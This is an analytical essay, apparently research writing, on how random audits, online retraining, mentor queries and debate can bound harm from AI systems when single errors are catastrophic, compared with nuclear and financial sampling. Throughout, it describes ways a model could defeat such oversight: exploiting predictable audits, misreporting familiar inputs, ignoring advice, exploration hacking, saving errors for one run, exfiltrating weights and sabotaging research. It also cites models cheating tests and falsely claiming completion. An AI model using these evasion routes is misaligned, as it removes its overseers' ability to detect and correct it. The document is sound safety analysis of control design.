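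Even if the bound holds, it may be too large to be reassuring. Suppose each of the coding system's changes is worth 1 unit, ρ is also 1, and the hidden constant is 1. The total value at stake is then *T*. If the developer retrains after a day, *k* is 10,000. After 100 days (a million changes), the bound on regret is 10 million, ten times the total value. The bound drops below the total value only when *T* exceeds *k*², which takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the developer retrains every half hour, *k* is about 200 and the bound drops below the total value after about four days.

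Christiano's factor of *k* is probably too pessimistic. A developer could divide the actions among *k* learners that take turns, so that each gets its feedback before it acts again. Each learner's regret is then about ρ√(T/k), which makes the total regret about ρ√(kT). With *k* = 10,000 and ρ = 1, the total regret falls below the total value after one day.

A better method for handling delays does not solve the problem of large errors, because in both versions doubling ρ quadruples the time before the bound gives any assurance. That calculation also assumes that the value at stake grows as the system does more work, but some of it may be fixed from the start, such as the value of keeping the model's weights secret. If one action can destroy a fixed value *V*, then ρ is at least *V*, and the bound on losses is at least *V*√*T*. Since no more than *V* can be lost, this bound gives no assurance,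 and it only gets larger with a longer deployment. Christiano therefore considered the bound meaningful only when ρ*k*, the total damage that can happen before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake.

Buhl and colleagues accept the same limit for their debate-based design. They expect some of their claims to fail when a few errors can do great harm, including the claim that the error rate will not drift upwards during deployment.

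### Learning from a few labels

Christiano's bound assumes a training signal for every action, but random audits supply one for only a few. The theory of *label-efficient prediction* covers this case. A label tells a learner how good its choice was, and each audit yields one. Helmbold and Panizza proposed the problem. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds on the best possible regret for a fixed number of labels.

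In the method described in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a learner starts by giving each of *N* candidate policies the same score.

1. For each action, the learner picks a policy at random, with chances in proportion to the scores, and follows it.
2. It tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p = m/T.
3. On heads, it finds out what each of the *N* policies would have lost on that action, and multiplies each policy's score by exp(−η × loss / p), where η sets how strongly it reacts.
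4. On tails, it changes nothing.

Dividing each audited loss by the audit rate *p* makes up for the actions that nobody checks. At a 2% rate, each audited loss counts 50 times, once for itself and 49 times for unaudited actions. The estimates are right on average but very noisy, because a rare serious error counts either 50 times or not at all.

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/(2p). The first part is the cost of reacting too weakly and the second the cost of reacting too strongly. Choosing η to make the sum as small as possible, and multiplying by ρ for losses between 0 and ρ, gives

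regret ≤ ρT√(2 ln N / m)

The average regret per action depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the number of actions. To keep the total below *M*, the learner needs

m = 2 ln N × (ρT/M)²

Doubling ρ therefore quadruples the labels needed. For the coding system with 100 candidate policies, 2 ln *N* is about 9.2. If ρ is 1, the learner needs 921 labels, a little over 9% of the day's changes. If ρ is 10, it needs about 92,000, but the system makes only 10,000 changes a day, so no audit budget can provide the guarantee. Even if the developer audits every change, the formula allows a regret of about 3,000 units, three times the unacceptable total.

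The table compares the four budgets. All of them assume perfect auditors, 10,000 changes and an unacceptable total of 1,000 units.

| Worst single error (ρ) | Bad actions needed (*b*) | Catch at least one, 95% | Average loss, if audits find nothing | Average loss, any pattern | Learn among 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 184 | 921 |
| 10 | 100 | 295 | 300 | 18,400 | 92,100 |
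| 100 | 10 | 2,589 | 3,000 | 1.8 million | 9.2 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9,500 | 30,000 | 184 million | 921 million |

When ρ is 10, auditing 3% of the changes will very probably catch at least one of the hundred bad actions needed for a disaster, but the learning guarantee is already unattainable. Catching one bad action is easier because the developer then decides what to do next, whereas the learning guarantee requires automatic retraining alone to keep the total loss down.

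The learning budget in the table is also for the expected regret, and the actual regret could differ enormously from it. *Prediction Learning and Games* gives a second bound that holds with any chosen probability. At 95%, this bound requires about 50,000 labels even when ρ is 1, though its constants are probably looser than necessary.

### How pessimistic the quadratic budget is

With only two candidate policies and *m* labels, every method has an expected regret of at least 0.14ρT/√m on some sequence of events. Even if the developer audits all 10,000 changes, this lower bound is 14ρ, so no method can guarantee an expected regret below 1,000 once ρ exceeds about 71.

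However, the proof of this result uses a sequence of outcomes close to coin tosses, unlike those of a well-behaved system with rare disasters. Even the better policy therefore errs almost half the time. With ρ at 71, it would do more than 300,000 units of harm in a day, so nobody would deploy it.

If one of the candidates never errs, the budget becomes linear in ρ, as it does for the average loss when audits find nothing. Suppose the learner follows the majority of the policies that no audit has yet proved wrong. Each time an audit reveals a mistake, at least half of those policies were wrong, and the learner discards them. After at most log₂ *N* such audits, only good policies remain. Since audits reveal a share m/T of all mistakes on average, the expected total number of mistakes is at most (T/m) × log₂ *N*.

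With 100 candidates, log₂ *N* is about 6.6. To keep the expected number of mistakes below *b*, the developer needs about 66 audits for ρ = 1, 664 for ρ = 10 and 6,644 for ρ = 100. These figures are far lower than the quadratic ones. But even if the developer audits everything, the bound still allows 6.6 mistakes, because this learner discards a wrong policy only after making a mistake. If two or three mistakes are enough to cause a disaster, the learner may find the right policy too late.

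The theory simplifies real deployments in ways that mostly favour the developer. It assumes each audit reveals what every candidate policy would have lost, which is much more information than a verdict on the action the model took. When audits give only indirect evidence about losses, the textbook's bound falls with the cube root of *m* instead of its square root, so doubling ρ multiplies the labels needed by eight.

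The theory also assumes that the learner applies each update as designed, so it does not cover a model that interferes with its own retraining. The world's behavior may depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier audits, but not on the next coin toss.

The formula requires far more labels for a neural network than for a list of 100 policies. For a network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, ln *N* is about 11 billion, and the required number of labels is about two trillion even for ρ = 1. Networks learn useful behaviour from far fewer examples, so the formula poorly predicts how many audits a real model needs. It is still useful for showing how a worst-case guarantee depends on ρ.

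### Choosing the audits and consulting before the action

A learner may need fewer labels if it chooses which ones to ask for. Castro, Hellström and van Erven's *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* gives methods that collect far fewer labels than standard procedures, but in the worst case they still ask for as many as the best possible regret requires. The saving is largest when the problem is easy. A selective rule also gives up some of the protection of a blind draw, since a model that knew the rule might work out which of its actions were unlikely to be audited.

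Asking before an action helps more than auditing it afterward. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a learner that can sometimes ask for the best action before it acts. If it gets feedback only when it asks, and it asks *m* times in *T* rounds, its regret is of order T²/m² once *m* exceeds about T^(2/3). For 10,000 changes, with one change per round, that threshold is about 464 queries.

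Multiplying by ρ and setting the result equal to *M* gives a budget of about T√(ρ/M), ignoring constant factors. Because the budget grows with the square root of ρ, doubling ρ raises it by only about 40%. For the coding system, the budget is 1,000 queries when ρ is 10 and about 3,200 when ρ is 100. It reaches all 10,000 changes when ρ equals *M*.

This rate is much better than audits after the fact can achieve, but the developer must have someone who knows the best action in advance. Regret also counts gains against losses. When the learner asks, it does at least as well as any fixed policy, and any surplus from those rounds can offset errors in others. That is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but if an unqueried change copies the model's weights to an outside computer, better work on the other changes does not undo the leak.

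## What can still be guaranteed when errors cannot be undone

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of getting through each action safely instead of adding up losses. A single certain disaster makes the product zero, so good work on the other actions cannot make up for it.

### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

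In their model, an AI system (the agent) acts for *T* rounds. In each round it sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error as well as larger disasters.

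The agent never observes its payoffs. This matches real life, where people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, however many rounds pass without a catastrophe.

Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's chance. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent makes one fatal choice in 10,000 rounds, so its payoff is 0 in that round and 1 in every other round. If the payoffs are added, the agent loses 1 unit in total, an average of 0.0001 per round, which is an excellent result by the standards of ordinary learning theory. If they are multiplied, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is zero, so its regret is 1, the worst possible value.

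The usual goal in online learning is *sublinear* regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than *T*. Christiano's √*T* bound is sublinear. Plaut and colleagues aim for *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret shrinks towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows. This is much harder. To have a 95% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds, an agent can average a risk of at most about 1 in 195,000 per round. For a million rounds, the limit is about 1 in 19.5 million.

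### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Suppose a system makes 10,000 changes, and in one of them the usual action would destroy something irreplaceable. If nothing distinguishes this trap from the other changes, an agent that asks about 200 of them has a 2% chance of asking about the trap, no better than a 2% random audit. That chance falls in longer deployments if the agent asks a shrinking share of the time. With √*T* questions in *T* rounds, it is 1% in 10,000 rounds and 0.1% in a million.

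Plaut and colleagues prove a version of this in an appendix, for inputs that can recur. In their proof, the mentor takes an unusual action for only one kind of input, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. Whatever rule the agent uses to decide when to ask, there can be far more kinds of input than questions, but few enough that each kind comes up many times. The agent then almost certainly meets the dangerous kind and probably never asks about it.

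The paper's main negative result, Theorem 4.1, holds even when an agent can apply advice about one situation to similar ones, as it might if real traps resemble other dangerous situations. The proof uses random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs and divides that range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent choose in another.

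Each wrong guess carries little risk in this construction, because risk can rise only gradually with distance from the edge, but the agent makes many wrong guesses. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and a value of 1 for the paper's limit on how fast risk can rise, the worst guess carries a 0.005% risk. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong about half the time in the rest. Its chance of getting through all million rounds is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to get through.

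By Theorem 4.1, any algorithm that questions the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case expected regret that approaches 1 as *T* grows. This is true even if the agent knows every input in advance. In the worst case, the mentor's policy has as many independent exceptions as the proof needs. Real deployments may not be like this, but a developer who wants a guarantee without near-constant supervision has to argue that safe behaviour follows a simpler pattern.

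### When asking for help does work

Plaut and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as its mentor while the share of the time it asks for help shrinks toward zero.

The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that ordinary online learning can handle. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*. If this dimension is *d*, a learner that is told the right answer after every attempt can keep its mistakes to at most *d*, whatever order the inputs come in. Some simple rules have no such limit. With "refuse whenever the risk score exceeds some threshold", for example, an adversary can keep choosing scores close to where the learner is still unsure. These rules do have a finite *VC dimension*, a weaker measure of complexity, which is enough if the inputs are random enough that nobody can aim them at one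 exact value.

The second condition is *local generalisation*, which means that advice transfers between similar inputs. If the agent applies the mentor's action for one input to another, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two inputs. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same response. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the condition fails unless the distance measure places the two spots far apart. This matters for software, where a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from one that deletes everything.

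The algorithm has two parts. One is a learner that scores candidate policies, much like the label-efficient learner in the previous section, and updates the scores by asking the mentor in a small random sample of rounds. The other checks each proposed action before the agent takes it. If the mentor has never recommended that action for a similar enough input, the agent asks the mentor. The learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the check limits how much harm any one mistake can do. With the right similarity threshold, the total added risk and the share of rounds spent asking both shrink towards zero.

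For inputs that lie on a line, the appendix gives a related algorithm with explicit constants. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer within that interval. When it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in two and asks again. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, *L* is 1, and the mentor's answer changes only once along the line, as with a threshold. The agent can then keep the added risk below 5% by asking in at most about 45% of 10,000 rounds, 4.5% of a million, or 0.45% of 100 million. Without such structure, an agent that asks at random would have to ask in 95% of rounds, however many there are, to have a 95% chance of asking about a single trap.

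The saving mostly disappears when inputs have many dimensions, because the agent needs advice on cases throughout a much larger space. The table shows how the general algorithm's bounds scale for a million rounds, with constant factors and logarithms set to 1, so the figures are rough.

| Dimensions of the input | Share of rounds spent asking | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
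| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

Language models represent their inputs with thousands of dimensions. Unless what makes an action dangerous can be described with far fewer, the agent would have to ask almost every time under this bound, which would still guarantee very little.

### An agent that asks sincerely

Unlike a random auditor, the mentor in this arrangement answers before the agent acts, so there is no latency, and this can prevent a disaster that takes only one action. The agent also asks mostly about unfamiliar cases. It still asks some questions at random, but those teach the learner, and the similarity check protects against serious mistakes.

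However, the proof assumes that the agent is a fixed procedure that asks whenever the distance exceeds the threshold and then does what the mentor would do. A model trying to copy out its own weights could report an unfamiliar situation as familiar, or ask and ignore the answer. A random audit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in this way, as long as the model can't predict or interfere with the random selection.

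A developer could run the similarity check outside the model, so that it doesn't rely on the model's own account. But a harmful action may be similar to harmless ones. Well-behaved systems routinely copy files, so the check would have to distinguish copying out model weights from ordinary copying by which files are copied and where they are sent.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgment, because an agent that takes a disastrous action incurs no regret if the mentor would approve it. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

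### Earning reward without a second chance

The 2024 paper requires only that an agent avoid catastrophe, which it can sometimes manage without doing anything useful. The paper ends with the question of whether an agent can also do its job well when some errors are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar conditions.

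In this setting, each action affects which situation the agent faces next, the agent may be unable to return from some situations, and nobody resets it. In the paper's Heaven or Hell example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without outside help cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one try.

How regret is measured also matters. Some earlier work compares the agent with a reference policy in the situations the agent has reached. An agent in Hell has no regret by that measure, because no action available there would earn more. The follow-up instead runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, nearly all the reward available.

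Using this stricter measure, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*, even with infinitely many possible situations. Their key step is to prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier, subconstant sense also loses little reward. Its total loss of reward is at most *T* + 1 times its bound on regret in the catastrophe problem, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero as that bound does. The guarantee has to cover every problem that meets the conditions, because an agent that avoids catastrophe in one particular world may still earn nothing there.

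The follow-up acknowledges that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how far each situation is from earlier ones, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem. The number of questions also grows almost as fast as *T* when there are many dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the improved bound still works out to questions in about half the rounds, ignoring constant factors. Collecting mentor decisions before deployment could reduce this considerably, because the agent would not have to ask about the whole space while working.

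### The four claims in the debate safety case

These results require a mentor who knows the safe action, and there may be no such person if an AI system is better at its work than its supervisors. The debate-based design by Buhl and colleagues is meant for this situation. It checks every action instead of a sample, and aims for the weaker guarantee that the system is right most of the time and works in a setting where its remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

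They present the design as a sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in a debate game, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides between them.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
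3. Online training keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Much of the evidence does not exist yet. For the first claim, developers need to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap because they don't know how to rule it out. They expect the accurate judges needed for the second claim to be one of the hardest parts. In their forum summary, they say that online training is meant to make the model behave as the training signal specifies, and they claim that it does this well enough only in low-stakes settings.

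The developers run two copies of the model. One answers their questions and cannot run code. The other does research in the offline, regularly reset data centre. The developers retrain the model every *k* steps. When the research paper is finished, a separate checker version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if every debate finds it true. Because debates assess every answer and action, the design rules out sampling failures, but recognition failures and some latency between retrainings remain.

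### How low the error rate has to be

The fourth claim depends on the number of bad actions needed, *b*, which the sketch calls *Z*. Nobody can tell in advance where the debate will fail or how much harm the failures will do. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the model uses every undetected error in one coordinated plan. They then ask whether one run is likely to contain as many as *Z* errors.

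The table gives the highest error rate at which a run of 10,000 actions still has a 95% chance of containing fewer than *b* bad actions, assuming that errors occur independently.

| Bad actions needed (*b*) | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84% |
| 20 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.0005% |

Going from 100 bad actions to one makes the requirement more than 1,600 times stricter. It is also optimistic to assume that errors are independent, because a model that chose when to misbehave could save its errors for a single run.

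Retraining more often does not solve this. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss over *T* actions could be of order

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

The first term is Christiano's bound, and retraining sooner reduces it by lowering *k*. The second term comes from errors that remain even when the model plays the debate game well. Retraining uses the same debates, so it cannot remove errors that those debates reward.

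The second term also grows faster. If the developer retrains after every action, so that *k* is 1, and ρ is 1, ε′ is 1% and the hidden constants are 1, the two terms are equal after 10,000 actions. After a million actions, the first is 1,000 units and the second is 10,000. If ρ is large, even a very small ε′ leaves a loss that no retraining schedule can reduce.

The safety case covers three ways the research copy could do serious harm: sabotaging the research by producing false papers, hiding malicious code in what it sends out, and copying itself out of the data centre. The sketch gives a detailed argument only for research sabotage. Of the three, sabotage is the most favourable case for a guarantee that tolerates some errors, because a false paper probably takes several bad actions to produce and has to get past repeated checks. Copying itself out might take the model far fewer bad actions,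 and the argument against that risk would depend mainly on how well the data centre is sealed.

Even for sabotage, the sketch lists several ways the argument could fail. The model might mislead people over a long period with statements that are technically true, or interfere with the resets or the online training. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying system. Any coordination would let errors accumulate beyond the number the calculation allows for a single run.

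### Two hopes for high-stakes settings

Two of the four claims fail in a high-stakes setting. The fourth fails by definition, since a few errors are enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. The third fails because online training corrects errors only after they have happened. If the developer can't rely on online training, it needs some other assurance that the model won't behave differently once deployed, whether because the situations are new or because the model only pretended to be aligned during training.

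Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to repair the argument, though they are far from confident in either. One is to apply something like online training before the system acts. The model would propose many candidate actions to reduce the losses further, and the developer would keep the error rate among them low. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth.

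If each of three candidates had an independent 1% chance of being bad, all three would be bad one time in a million. But candidates from one model are likely to share its faults. If the debate cannot detect a bad candidate, that candidate may be selected. Generating more candidates therefore helps most with errors that the debate can already detect.

The other hope is that the evidence for the first two claims could also be useful beyond them. Ruling out exploration hacking may require a method for finding situations in which the model would behave badly. Developers might use the same method to create training data that closely resembles deployment, so that fewer situations are new when the model is released. Buhl and colleagues also think a proven limit on the error rate should make people more confident that the model isn't egregiously misaligned. They suggest human judges may make fewer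 mistakes about severe errors than about minor ones, so the remaining errors would be mostly harmless. That is plausible for crude harms, but a severe error in a technical argument may be no easier to spot than a minor one.

### Is AI research inside a company low-stakes?

The design would still be valuable if some very consequential work were low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues think alignment research by early, carefully confined systems might be low-stakes. A company could then use those systems to learn how to make later, more dangerous ones safe.

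*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its four authors with the debate sketch, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that AI systems could do convincing but seriously mistaken alignment research even if none of them is trying to sabotage it. A company that relied on that research to decide whether its next model is safe might deploy a misaligned model by mistake. Errors that did no harm inside the data centre could then contribute to a decision that nobody can reverse.

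The argument starts from the difficulty of checking the work. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect tests and judge what the results imply. Their judgements may be wrong in systematic ways. If people use those judgements to train AI systems to do research, the systems will learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike those people make, and produce far more work than people can check carefully.

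Correct papers can mislead too if people combine them badly. Suppose the next model is dangerous, and a company has ten studies that each have a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the studies fail independently, all ten miss it about 6 times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that they all share a false assumption that would make them miss the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared assumptions to be more common in AI-written research, because the AI systems may share weights, training data and training methods. They add that existing debate methods do not deal well with evidence whose uncertainties are linked this way.

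The paper relies on argument and examples, and does not measure how often automated research contains such errors. It cites developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can produce misleading work without a long-term plan. They are weaker evidence about errors that survive expert review, because reviewers caught these and the tasks were chosen to be impossible.

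The two papers are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the low-stakes claim may hold for a single research run but not for the whole research programme. The 2025 sketch counts the bad actions in one isolated run, after which the data centre is reset. But the developers keep the papers from every run and may base later decisions on all of them, and resetting the computers doesn't remove a false belief that the company has already adopted.

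How serious an error in the research is depends on what the company does with the results. People can notice and go back if a mistaken paper leads to a slower coding tool, but they may not get the chance if it persuades the company to release a dangerous model. Random audits of the research would do little about an error that the auditors share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI systems condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people can examine closely. This would leave less to check and fewer hidden links between studies, but the company would still have to make the final judgement before it could observe the result.

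## How nuclear inspectors and financial auditors handle large single losses

Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors have used random sampling to detect concealed losses since at least the 1970s. A state may hide the removal of plutonium from a store, and an employee may hide a theft behind false invoices. How much inspectors and auditors check depends on how much loss a single item could hide. If one item could hide an unacceptable loss on its own, they are certain or almost certain to check it.

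### What counts as an unacceptable loss of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to verify that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity corresponds to *M*, the unacceptable harm in the earlier formulas.

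These figures are expert judgements. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group worked on the agency's detection goals for several years before submitting numerical estimates in 1977.

A state could take a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action, which the IAEA calls *abrupt diversion*, or in small amounts over time, which it calls *protracted diversion*. Inspectors look for protracted diversion by comparing what entered and left a plant over a long period with what remains. In very large plants, measurement errors can add up to enough to hide the loss. An abrupt diversion may be over long before anyone makes this comparison, so inspectors also visit in between to check the inventory.

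### Sampling a store of containers

Inspectors rarely need to measure every container in a store. They choose a probability β of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept, and work out *b*, the smallest number of containers a state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. (The IAEA writes this number as *D*.) If the store holds *N* containers, the number to measure is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/b))

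rounded up. This is the earlier detection formula, solved for the number of checks. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%.

The table applies the formula to a store of 200 containers of plutonium.

| Plutonium per container | Containers needed for 8 kg (*b*) | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 kg | 40 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
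| 1 kg | 8 | 6 | 17 | 51 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |

Suppose a state wants to remove 8 kg of nuclear material from a store of 200 containers. If each container holds 0.2 kg, the state has to empty 40 of them, and inspectors who measure 12 have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 40. If each holds 8 kg, the state has to empty only one. Inspectors then have to measure 180 containers for the same 90% chance, so sampling saves them very little work.

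Besides measuring a sample of containers, inspectors can count all of them, which takes much less work. A state that removes a container must then leave a dummy in its place to keep the count right. Seals and surveillance cover the time between visits. The measurements therefore only have to find what these other checks would miss.

The formula assumes that all the containers hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines cases where the amounts vary and the state empties as few containers as possible. Suppose 200 containers hold 1 kg on average, but two of them hold 4 kg each. Inspectors who rely on the average assume that a state must empty eight containers, so they measure 51. But the state can take the same amount from the two large ones, and the chance that inspectors measure at least one of those is about 45%, half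 of what they intended. They can avoid this by putting the two large containers in a separate group and measuring both.

A state could also take a little from many containers. If it removes 0.2 kg from each of 40 containers that hold 1 kg, a random sample of 51 containers will include about ten of the 40, but a quick measurement may not reveal that a fifth of the contents is missing. Inspectors therefore divide the sample among several methods, using quick tests to find empty containers and more precise ones to find small shortfalls. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of identifying it as falsified, like *p* and *q* in the detection formula.

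### How often inspectors visit

A state that removes plutonium still needs time to make a bomb from it. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

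In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA said that detection time should roughly match this conversion time. It set goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further processing. It accepted longer intervals in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

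For the most dangerous material, the interval between inspections only loosely matches the time needed to make weapon components. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the next inspection, though it would also need time for transport and assembly.

A fixed schedule also lets the state choose a safe time to act. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, a book on the mathematics of inspection, distinguish inspections that a plant's operator can observe from those it can't, because an operator that has seen the inspectors leave can plan accordingly. If inspectors come on one random day each month and come on the 2nd, the operator knows they won't return that month. If instead there is a 1 in 30 chance of a visit every day, regardless of earlier visits, the last visit doesn't help the operator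 predict the next. A state that needs ten days to act then has a 29% chance of being visited in that time, whichever day it starts, and a state that needs sixty days has an 87% chance.

At some fuel plants, the operator submits its operating data almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date, so the operator cannot revise the record to suit the visit. For facilities that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the standard agreements allow continuous inspection, in which inspectors watch the key operations as they happen.

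Periodic inspections can prevent harm only if there is a delay between the theft and the disaster. Copied model weights need no conversion before use, so that delay is short.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Financial auditors use uniform samples to estimate how often people break a rule. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) gives a minimum sample of 58 transactions when an organisation's controls don't work. If all 58 are in order, the auditors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of transactions break the rule. But if one transaction in 10,000 hides a large theft, the sample has only a 0.6% chance of including it.

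To look for misstated amounts, auditors can use *monetary-unit sampling*, which treats each dollar as the unit to sample. Horgan describes a common version:

1. The auditors list the items and keep a running total of their recorded values.
2. They divide the total into equal intervals.
3. They pick a random dollar in the first interval, and then the dollar at the same position in every later interval.
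4. They examine each item that contains a picked dollar.

HighBond's audit software guidance, *Monetary unit sampling*, gives the example of a $1,000 invoice, which is four times as likely to be picked as a $250 invoice.

Suppose a company's invoices total $10 million, and the auditors decide to accept errors of up to $300,000, or 3% of the total. They call this limit the *tolerable misstatement*. By the rule of three, a sample of 100 dollars with no errors gives 95% confidence that less than 3% of the dollars are wrong, so the interval is $10 million divided by 100, or $100,000. If the random start is $37,000, the auditors examine the invoices that contain the 37,000th dollar, the 137,000th, the 237,000th and so on.

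An invoice for $40,000 has a 40% chance of selection. An invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to contain a picked dollar, so the auditors always examine it. If a thief invents $300,000 of invoices, the chance of finding at least one is 100% for a single invoice, about 96% for 30 invoices of $10,000 scattered through the list, and about 95% for 300 of $1,000. The chance is at least about 95% however the thief divides the sum.

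Sampling by dollar also needs far fewer checks than a uniform sample of invoices. Suppose the $10 million consists of ten invoices for $300,000 and 7,000 for $1,000. Thirty of the 100 picked dollars fall on the ten large invoices and 70 on small ones, so the auditors examine 80 invoices, including all ten large ones. A uniform sample would need about 6,660 invoices to have a 95% chance of including one particular large invoice.

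GAO's auditors test more when the risk of a serious misstatement is higher. They generally want at least 95% assurance from their tests when that risk is high, 86% when it is moderate and 63% when it is low. If exactly the tolerable amount were wrong, the samples for these levels would contain three, two or one of the wrong dollars on average. In the example, the interval would be $100,000, $150,000 or $300,000. Even the longest interval is no larger than the tolerable misstatement, so the auditors will always examine any invoice that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself.

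US rules for auditing listed companies achieve the same result more directly. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors should examine every item for which they judge that no sampling risk is justified, such as an item whose misstatement could equal or exceed the tolerable misstatement. They sample only from the remaining items.

Accounts can contain errors even when a sample of them has none. The US National Academies point out that the usual estimate of uncertainty falls to zero when a sample has no errors, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. Auditors who use monetary-unit sampling therefore add a minimum allowance, called *basic precision*, even if they find nothing wrong. This allowance is about $300,000 in the example.

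### Knowing an item's size before sampling

The graded audit of code changes described earlier works the same way, but the developer first has to estimate how much harm each change could do. Auditors already have a recorded value for each invoice, and nuclear inspectors have a declared weight for each container. These figures also limit the loss, because a container cannot lose more plutonium than it holds, and a false invoice usually cannot overstate a company's assets by more than its own value.

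Monetary-unit sampling becomes unreliable when the recorded values are wrong. If a company records a $300,000 debt as $3,000, the debt has only a 3% chance of selection at a sampling interval of $100,000. If the company leaves the debt out, the chance is zero. According to the PCAOB standard, auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They need to sample another source that includes the missing items. For example, they could sample later payments to find unrecorded purchases, or shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

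An AI developer could follow this example by sampling from records that the model does not write, such as a list of every connection to an outside computer. The developer could also estimate an action's possible harm from what it can access rather than how it looks. An action on a computer that cannot reach the model's weights cannot copy them, whatever the command. The developer would then examine every action with dangerous access and sample the rest. This saves work only if few actions have such access. If a coding system can reach the weights or the release system throughout its work, the developer would have to examine almost all of its actions.

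Access limits are less useful for estimating the harm from a security hole, because that harm depends on where people later install the program and who finds the hole. The developer may not know either when choosing what to audit.

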